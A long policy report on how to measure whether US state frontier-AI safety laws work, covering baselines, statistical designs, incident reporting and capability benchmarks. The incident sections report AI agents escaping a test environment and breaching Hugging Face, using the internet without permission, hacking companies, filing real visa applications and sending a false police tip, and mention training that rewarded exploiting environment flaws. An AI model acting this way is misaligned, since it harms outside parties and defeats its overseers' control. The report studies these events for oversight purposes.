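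New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, so at the beginning of December 2026 less than a month remains to collect baseline data. But the companies it covers already have to follow California's law, so a before-and-after study could estimate only what New York adds, mostly registration and a shorter deadline for incident reports.

The most valuable baseline that can still be collected is for the Illinois audits, which begin in January 2028 and have no equivalent in California or New York. There is a whole year to record how closely companies follow their own safety frameworks when no auditor is checking. A trial audit in early 2027, with the methods that auditors will use in 2028, would give a direct comparison. Early 2027 is better than late 2027 because Latham & Watkins is already advising clients to look for auditors and put their internal records in order.

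### One model for fifty states

Comparing states that have a law with states that don't can miss the law's effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states and everywhere else. Suppose SB 53 leads a company to make its model safer, and harms in California fall from 12 to 9 per million uses. Harms also fall from 12 to 9 in Texas, where people use the same model. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of −3 − (−3) = 0, and it would still give 0 if the law had eliminated the harm in both states.

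In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer argues that states can't serve as separate laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rule for the whole country. He offers this as a reason to keep California and New York from dictating AI policy. His point about laboratories is correct for a model that a company sells nationwide, even if one disagrees with his conclusion about those two states.

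State comparisons work better for laws on how local businesses use AI. An employer in Colorado can change how it screens job applicants while one in Kansas carries on as before. But these laws have been less stable. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that a December 2025 presidential order threatening to withhold federal funding led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation. The order didn't stop California, New York or Illinois.

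Congress could remove the differences between states by overriding their AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. But in December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Fewer states may also remain without an AI safety law, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

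States without such laws were never a usable comparison for models sold nationwide, so researchers would lose little if those states were no longer available for comparison. Losing the records would be a bigger problem, because if a federal law suspended SB 53, companies could stop sending California their incident reports, and the series would end just when researchers needed it to judge the change. Kay and Migueis recommend that regulators who narrow a rule keep collecting data from the firms it used to cover.

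Data from Illinois could stop being comparable even if the state's law is never repealed. The law lets a company comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, once the state has designated that standard and the company has declared that it will use it. The state should record the date of every declaration so that later researchers know which rules a company was following.

### Companies on either side of a threshold

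Comparing companies above and below the threshold avoids the problem of nationwide models, because those below it have no legal duty to change anything. But there are few companies to compare.

A permutation test shows how much this matters. Researchers first assume that the law had no effect, so each company's harm rate would have changed by the same amount whether or not the law covered it. They then consider every group of companies that the law could have covered. The p-value is the share of these groups that improved at least as much, compared with the other companies, as the group the law actually covered.

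With ten companies, of which the law covers one, there are only ten possible choices. Even if the covered company improved more than all the others, the p-value is 1/10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. If the law covers three of the ten, the number of possible groups is

$$\binom{10}{3} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 120,$$

so the p-value can't be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008. If the law covers all ten, there is only one possible group and the p-value is always 1.

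The minimum is also hard to reach. Suppose the changes in harms per million uses at the ten companies are −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0 and +1. If the law covers the companies with the three largest falls, the p-value is 1/120. If it covers the ones at −5, −4 and −2, eight of the 120 possible groups of three did at least as well, and the p-value rises to 0.067. Collecting more data from each company would make its figure more precise but wouldn't lower the minimum, because there would still be only ten companies.

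The test also assumes that every group of companies was equally likely to be covered, but the state laws target large companies. Large developers may have more cautious customers, or more users trying to misuse their models, so their harm rates might have changed differently from smaller developers' rates even without the laws. Several years of data from before the laws would show whether the rates were already changing differently.

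As in any threshold study, the baseline should include each developer's actual revenue and training computation, especially since legislators may move the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that they should, and Bommasani and colleagues also want thresholds that can change, including what they measure if necessary. The actual figures would also let researchers study models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which are subject to the EU's extra duties but fall below the states' threshold.

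### Start dates, foreign developers and a company's own past

The laws start at different times, but this helps researchers less than it usually would because each law starts on the same day for nearly every company it covers. Some companies are exceptions because they qualify later, as they grow. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in 2028 gets the heavier duties later than one that passed it in 2025, and Illinois gives newly qualifying companies 90 days before the audit requirement applies. But a company that has just passed $500 million is probably growing fast, so its users, staff and products will be changing at the same time as its legal duties.

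Developers abroad are another possible comparison group, but these laws may cover some of them too, since the Illinois act also applies to companies that deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Foreign developers also have laws at home. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that China already required developers to register models and label AI-generated content. A comparison between American and Chinese companies would therefore reflect the difference between two sets of rules, combined with every other difference between the two industries.

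That leaves comparing a company with its own past, which can mislead because AI changes so quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, notes that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A before-and-after count of incidents would probably make SB 53 look harmful, even though the main change was that models had become more capable.

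Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing different risks within the same company, much as NHTSA compared drivers with passengers to judge the steering column. The state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not risks such as bad medical advice. Suppose a company's models fail 10 percent of safety tests on the covered risks before the law and 5 percent after it, while failures on other risks fall from 10 to 8 percent. The 2-point drop on other risks is the general improvement, so the law might account for the remaining 3 points of the drop on covered risks.

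The estimate would be too high if the company moved staff from the other risks to the covered ones, and too low if the law made it more careful about everything. Still, this design works without a company that the law doesn't cover, which is a large advantage when there may not be a suitable one. It requires old models, or thorough old test results, for both kinds of risk.

Companies' publications are much easier to study. Developers were releasing long documents about their models' risks before any law required it, and many of those documents will still be available in 2030. Researchers could compare the tests each company disclosed before and after SB 53. But this would only show whether the law produced more disclosure, and a company can disclose more without making its models safer.

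### Laws written with evaluation in mind

Legislators can create better comparisons when they write the law. Kay and Migueis recommend several ways to do this and take most of their examples from finance.

One approach is to use tiers, with stricter rules for some firms than for others, as the AI laws already do. Kay and Migueis suggest starting with a narrow group of firms, evaluating the rule, and then widening or shrinking the group. They also warn that one threshold often triggers several rules at once. The Dodd-Frank Act subjected banks with more than $50 billion in assets to stress tests, liquidity rules and risk-management requirements together, so it is difficult to tell which rule had which effect. The $500 million threshold in the AI laws also triggers several rules at once, but Illinois is adding audits at a threshold that California already uses. If other duties stay the same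 in 2028, researchers may be able to separate the audits' effect from that of the earlier rules.

Staggering the audits' start dates would make them even easier to evaluate. American banks adopted a new accounting standard for expected loan losses at different dates, some before the pandemic. Kay and Migueis cite a study which found that the early adopters' reserves responded substantially more to the economic outlook during the pandemic. The different dates gave the researchers a comparison group, even though nobody had staggered them for research.

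Suppose Illinois had six large frontier developers to audit. If all six start in January 2028, there is no comparison group. If the state randomly picks three to start a year before the rest, there are 20 ways to pick them and the lowest possible p-value is 1/20. If it starts one developer each quarter in random order, there are 720 possible orders and the minimum falls to 1/720. The last developer would then have its first audit 15 months after the first developer. The legislature would have to amend the law to allow staggered starts, and the developers still waiting could learn from the early audits and improve in advance. Kay and Migueis add that staggering mostly reveals short-term effects, because the comparison group soon comes under the rule too.

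Random assignment is also possible within companies. For banks, Kay and Migueis propose guaranteeing everyone an adequate minimum of supervision and randomly varying how often supervisors examine each bank, or the size of the examination team, above that level. An AI regulator could do the same with extra testing. If six companies release 24 models between them and the regulator picks 12 at random for a deeper review, there are about 2.7 million possible selections, so a randomization test could reach a much lower p-value than if whole companies were assigned. Companies would presumably apply what they learned from a reviewed model to their other models, which would make the reviews look less effective than they were.

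Some people will find it unfair to treat companies differently by lottery. Kay and Migueis reply that governments already use lotteries for military drafts and juries, and that randomising a policy is easiest to defend when its effects are uncertain and the unequal treatment does little harm. By that standard, a regulator could reasonably choose at random which developers get an additional review, but not which developers are excused from basic precautions against a catastrophe.

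Pilots apply a rule to a few firms for a limited time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ran one that raised the minimum price step for some stocks from one cent to five. Many pilots are voluntary, which makes their results weaker evidence because firms that expect to do well are more likely to join. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The review's records could be useful later if they show which developers declined as well as which took part.

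The remaining recommendation is dual reporting. Kay and Migueis describe a well-known case where it was missing. The Census Bureau changed its annual survey of health insurance just as the Affordable Care Act took effect, which made it much harder to tell how far the law had increased coverage. The same could easily happen with the AI laws if Congress replaces the states' incident reports with a federal form. Having companies file both forms for a year would prevent this, with little extra work for those that already have a system for the old one.

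### How much evidence should come before a law

People who work on AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt far-reaching measures. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues think such demands tend to favour inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, it had flown successfully nine times. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests also used calls for more research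 to put off regulation for years. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties which the essay didn't disclose. That criticism is fair, but the essay's argument could still be right.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reports.

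They answer the objection that all this would burden developers by arguing that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that leading companies have already promised to do much of it. They don't estimate the cost, so a baseline should include the staff time that companies spend on testing and documentation before each duty begins. A later study could then check the claim about cost.

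The California report shows that the two sides have more in common than their quarrel suggests. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical cases as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The two sides disagree mainly over how much proof to require before setting a binding limit, such as giving the government power to block a model.

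Recording a baseline is compatible with either answer. Those who want strong evidence need the earlier measurements to get it. For Casper and colleagues, the recording is a process measure. It needn't delay anything, because data collection can begin while legislators are still debating and continue after they vote. An opponent of regulation could still use it to cause delay by insisting on three years of baseline data before any law. Starting without a complete baseline would make the evaluation less certain, but that may matter much less than three more years of harm.

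SB 53 is a process law in this sense. Singer and colleagues describe its purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Its incident reports began when the law did, so they can't be a baseline for SB 53 itself, but they can be one for the Illinois audits or a future federal law.

Researchers would need access to incident reports, but Illinois plans to give them very little. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before final passage, exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. The state would publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2029. Companies that redact a published document would have to keep the redacted information for five years. Information redacted in 2028 could therefore be gone by 2033, when a federal law that took effect in 2030 would barely have been in force long enough to evaluate.

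## AI incident reports: separating harm from use and from reporting

Much of the public record of harm from AI comes from the news. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, began as an attempt to give AI an archive like aviation's accident records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

An archive of this kind helps companies avoid repeating one another's mistakes, and even one well-described example of each failure is very useful for that. But a baseline needs every instance, or at least a known fraction of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that news-based collections capture only a fraction of the harm, and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread ones.

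The two collections also define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD requires actual harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights, and files events that could plausibly have led to harm as "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no consensus definition in July 2025.

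### What companies must report to governments

Confidential reports to governments may eventually provide better counts. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
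- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers events that harm nobody. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York will use the same definition from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline.

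The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, companies have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. These reports go to national authorities, while providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues observe that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

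California accepts incident reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports and summaries, but Cal OES must give the legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the schedule in State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists one for every year to 2038.

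Researchers can't use an anonymised total to compare companies before and after a law. The office could fix this without naming anyone by giving each developer a permanent code in its own files. A larger problem is that SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to state how much people were using the model. It specifies only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

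### Why a count can rise while harm per use falls

The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

$$\text{reports} = E \times h \times p$$

Here $E$ is exposure (the number of uses), $h$ is harm per use, and $p$ is the chance that someone reports a given harm. In this invented example, use doubles from one year to the next, and so does the chance of reporting:

| | First year | Second year |
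|---|---|---|
| Uses (millions) | 10 | 20 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 60 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chance of reporting | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 100 | 240 |

Reports rise by 140 percent while harm per use falls by 40 percent, because use and the reporting rate both double and $2.4 / (2 \times 2) = 0.6$. A researcher who knew about the growth in use but not the change in reporting would divide 2.4 by 2 and conclude that harm per use had risen by a fifth. The people affected might care more about total harm, which did rise by a fifth.

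The chance that an incident is reported is usually the hardest of the three to measure, and any law that requires reports is meant to raise it. One way to estimate it is to compare two independent sources of reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Suppose a company's monitors catch 60 incidents in a year, people report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors caught half of the incidents that people reported, so their 60 incidents are probably about half of the true total, which would be 120. The two lists contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 went unrecorded. If obvious incidents are more likely to reach both lists, the true total is higher.

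Better detection can inflate a count of software vulnerabilities in the same way. Suppose AI tools make flaws much easier to find, and the number recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. Many of these flaws would have been in the software for years, so the doubling wouldn't show that programs had become twice as insecure.

Suppose also that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent as the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. The number of exploited flaws would then double too, from 700 to 1,400. If AI had only turned up obscure flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen. Attackers may have been busier or had a longer published list to choose from, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. Recording when each flaw entered the code, as well as when someone found it, would help researchers separate new flaws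 from old ones that had only just been found.

### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate harm from use when the data are poor. The analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. In their main example, the analyst asks in how many conversations per year someone in the United States seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot either encourages them or fails to discourage them.

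The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. If none exists, the analyst combines several partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines how much confidence to place in the result.

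Finally, the analyst puts the trend into one of four categories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Use falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Trends that are too flat or too uncertain are "unclassifiable". The labels don't describe the amount of harm. In the invented example above, the trend would be "mitigating" even though total harm had risen.

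Counts of self-harm conversations differed widely between the incident databases. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost entirely because two of them summarised many conversations. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

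They therefore turned to partial sources, mainly OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published figures on how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They applied OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, whose weekly American users they estimated had grown from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

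| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by two thirds, but harm per conversation fell by 44 percent, so the trend was "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues made the rough assumption that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The trend was mitigating in 58.6 percent of their simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6 percent and escalating in 9.8 percent.

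This is far more informative than counting news stories, but nearly all of the fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's figures on its own models. User growth hardly affects the fall, because the estimates of harm and exposure use the same user numbers. If a third of the 2025 conversations were with other companies' chatbots, and those chatbots hadn't improved at all since 2024, the share of undesired responses in 2025 would be about 42 percent instead of 33, and the fall since 2024 would be 30 percent instead of 44.

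Yearly totals also don't show when the change happened. The researchers' inputs imply about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. The total for 2025 was higher because, until August, a rapidly growing number of people used models that responded badly. Anyone evaluating a law that took effect mid-year would need monthly figures. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that existing data would rarely match the dates of a policy.

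Deliberate misuse is even harder to classify because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks often go unreported. Neither cyberattacks nor deepfake scams could be classified.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were apparently trying to complete a cybersecurity test.

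California said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and its threshold for a catastrophic risk is far higher. The state's first summary may therefore omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. If it does, a researcher who used it as a baseline would underestimate that year's incidents.

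Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that, under federal law, a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour exposes data, hurts consumers, affects investors or triggers an industry-specific rule. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

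Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen SB 53. If California widens its definition of an incident in, say, 2028, the number of recorded incidents will jump whether or not the models have become more dangerous. To make the counts before and after the change easier to compare, the state could ask developers now for a confidential count of the 2026 events that a broader definition would include, while the logs and the staff who remember them are still available.

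The breach also shows why near misses belong in a baseline. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. But Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI.

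The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance in 2026 called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers development, evaluation and ordinary use, and doesn't require harm to an outsider. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The breach would clearly count as a control incident, and some of the unauthorised internet access before it might too.

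Even with a shared definition, people have to decide how many incidents to count. OpenAI's agents also entered an account at another service, a customer's systems at a third company, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website when it was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. This could reasonably count as one incident or 20. Recording both the number of failures and the number of harmful actions would let later researchers choose which to use.

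If companies often take months to detect or disclose incidents, the most recent months will always look safer than they were. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic detected this only in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Suppose a company has 10 incidents every month but takes three months to notice half of them. A researcher who downloads the data at the end of December will find 10 incidents for each month up to September but only about 5 for each month since, so a law that took effect in October will seem to have halved the rate.

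### Cost, confidentiality and candour

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made seven proposals for better reporting in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious cases. Governments would also specify which data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and make sure that developers fix failures and share what they learned. GovAI also suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

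Fully investigating every near miss would be wasteful, since near misses could greatly outnumber incidents and a baseline mostly needs counts. A company could investigate serious events, fill in a short form for near misses, and keep a random sample of ordinary sessions for comparison. If 1 session in 10,000 goes wrong, a sample of a million would contain about 100 such cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent.

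Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because logs contain trade secrets, security weaknesses and private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't reliably protect the people in a dataset. For conversations with the public, it may be better to keep monthly counts for a long time and most of the text only briefly. Logs from a company's own training runs and tests, where the Hugging Face breach began, contain much less private information about customers. Trade secrets and security weaknesses are good reasons to restrict access to those logs, but much weaker reasons to delete them.

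The hardest objection is that companies may stop being candid. As Hoefer points out, a report that explains what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), and other companies will have noticed. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law already gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting.

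Legal protection seems most justified for reports of near misses. The victim of a break-in may discover it and go public, but often only the developer knows about a near miss, so a count of near misses depends almost entirely on developers' honesty. Protecting these reports also does little to weaken accountability, since there is no victim to compensate. Protection for reports of serious incidents is harder to justify, and legislators could limit it to the report itself, so that courts could still use other evidence. Any legal protection would also make companies more likely to report, so the count would rise when it began. If a pilot started with a randomly chosen half of the companies, researchers could measure that increase.

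Keeping no logs may not protect a company from prosecutors. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and what people had told it to do. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo singles out "zero data retention", in which a model's provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memo gives companies a reason to keep records, though it creates no new duty to do so.

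GovAI's proposals would do less for open models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, and note that developers of open models can't easily observe incidents. Until reporting is that broad, a baseline built from developers' reports will cover only part of AI use, and that part will shrink if open models become more popular.

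### What to keep

A record that could support an evaluation in 2030 would contain the following:

- Near misses, as a separate series from incidents, with a note of what stopped each one from becoming an incident.
- Incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, labelled by stage. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, so records from training may help to explain what a model does later.
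- Activity logs for every incident and near miss, and for a random sample of other test sessions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers retain such logs along with documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent used. The logs should include the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the model version. Ten years would be a sensible minimum, since a law passed in 2030 might not be ready for evaluation until 2035.
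- The exact definition of an incident in force on each date, and the date of every change to it or to the monitoring tools, with a year of dual reporting after any change of definition. Each incident also needs three dates: when it happened, when someone discovered it and when the company reported it.
- Monthly measures of use, broken down by model, country and type of task. For public chatbots these could be conversations and active users, and for agents in training or testing, the number of runs and the hours they lasted.
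- A yearly estimate of how much goes unreported, from comparing independent sources or from planting harmless test incidents and seeing how many the monitors catch. If a company plants 50 and its monitors catch 30, they miss about 40 percent of incidents like those.

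## AI capabilities: recording what models could do on a given date

If models change during the period being studied, researchers can't tell whether a law worked from incident counts and usage data alone, even if the counts are complete. They also need a dated record of what the best models could do, starting before the law.

Suppose an index of model capability was 3, 4 and 5 in the three years before a law, while harms per million uses were 8, 10 and 12. In the year after the law, the index reaches 7 and the harm rate reaches 13. The harm rate has risen by 1 since the year before, which suggests that the law failed. Projecting the earlier yearly trend gives a rate of 14, which suggests that the law prevented 1 harm per million uses. But the rate had been rising by 2 for each point on the index, so the expected rate at an index of 7 is 16, and the law may have prevented 3.

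The law may also have slowed the growth of AI capabilities, for instance by making companies test their models for longer. If the capability index would have reached 8 without the law, the expected harm rate without it was 18, and the law prevented 5. A study that compares only equally capable models would miss 2 of those 5, because it leaves out the harm prevented by slower progress. For other harms, such as bad medical advice, more capable models may do less damage, so harm could fall after a law that had no effect, and the law would look like a success.

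### How tests wear out

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This took fourteen months, much less time than a law needs to get from first draft to evaluation. Epoch AI also revised the test during that time, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable unless someone works out what the 2025 models would have scored on the revised version.

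In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded, partly from extra evidence Anthropic had shared, that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Since no single test lasts, a long series has to join several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by assuming that a score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

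$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent. Models four and five units above it score 98.2 and 99.3 percent, a difference of about half a question on a 50-question test.

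For example, suppose we set the old test's difficulty to 0 and $\alpha_b$ to 1 for both tests. A model that scores 88 percent on the old test has an ability of 2. The same model scores 27 percent on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must be 3. A later model is run only on the new test and scores 73 percent, which puts its ability at 4, two units above the first model. Without a model that was run on both tests, nobody could have worked out the new test's difficulty or compared the later model's 73 percent with the older scores.

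Each new test has two unknowns, $\alpha_b$ and $D_b$, so finding them takes at least two shared models, and many more to average out the noise. Somebody has to run these models on the new test before their developers withdraw them. The best time is before the old test saturates, when several models still have middling scores on it.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with scores on at least four. They found that the best models' ability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found an acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem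 at length before answering. A baseline for SB 53 that starts before the debate over SB 1047 would therefore cover two rates of progress.

The method describes progress over several years well but is much less reliable over a few months. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but they also found an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. The single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. Anyone judging a law on cyberattacks should therefore keep a separate series for hacking ability.

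Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units. A degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but on an AI index the step from 4 to 5 might be a small improvement and the step from 5 to 6 an enormous one. If he is right, the index can still show that one model is better than another, but the calculation at the start of this section may be badly wrong, because it assumed that every point adds the same amount of harm. I think he is mostly right. Later researchers could partly avoid the problem by comparing models they rank as roughly equal, some released before the law and some after it, because this requires only the ordering.

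### Measuring by the length of a task

METR's best-known measure uses human working time as its scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do each task and record how long they take. They then run the model on the same tasks, six times each, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In outline,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

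where $t$ is how long the task takes a person and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is $h$, the length of task at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. This is the same kind of equation as before, except that the difficulty comes from human times and not from other models' scores. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

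The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR updated the measure in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

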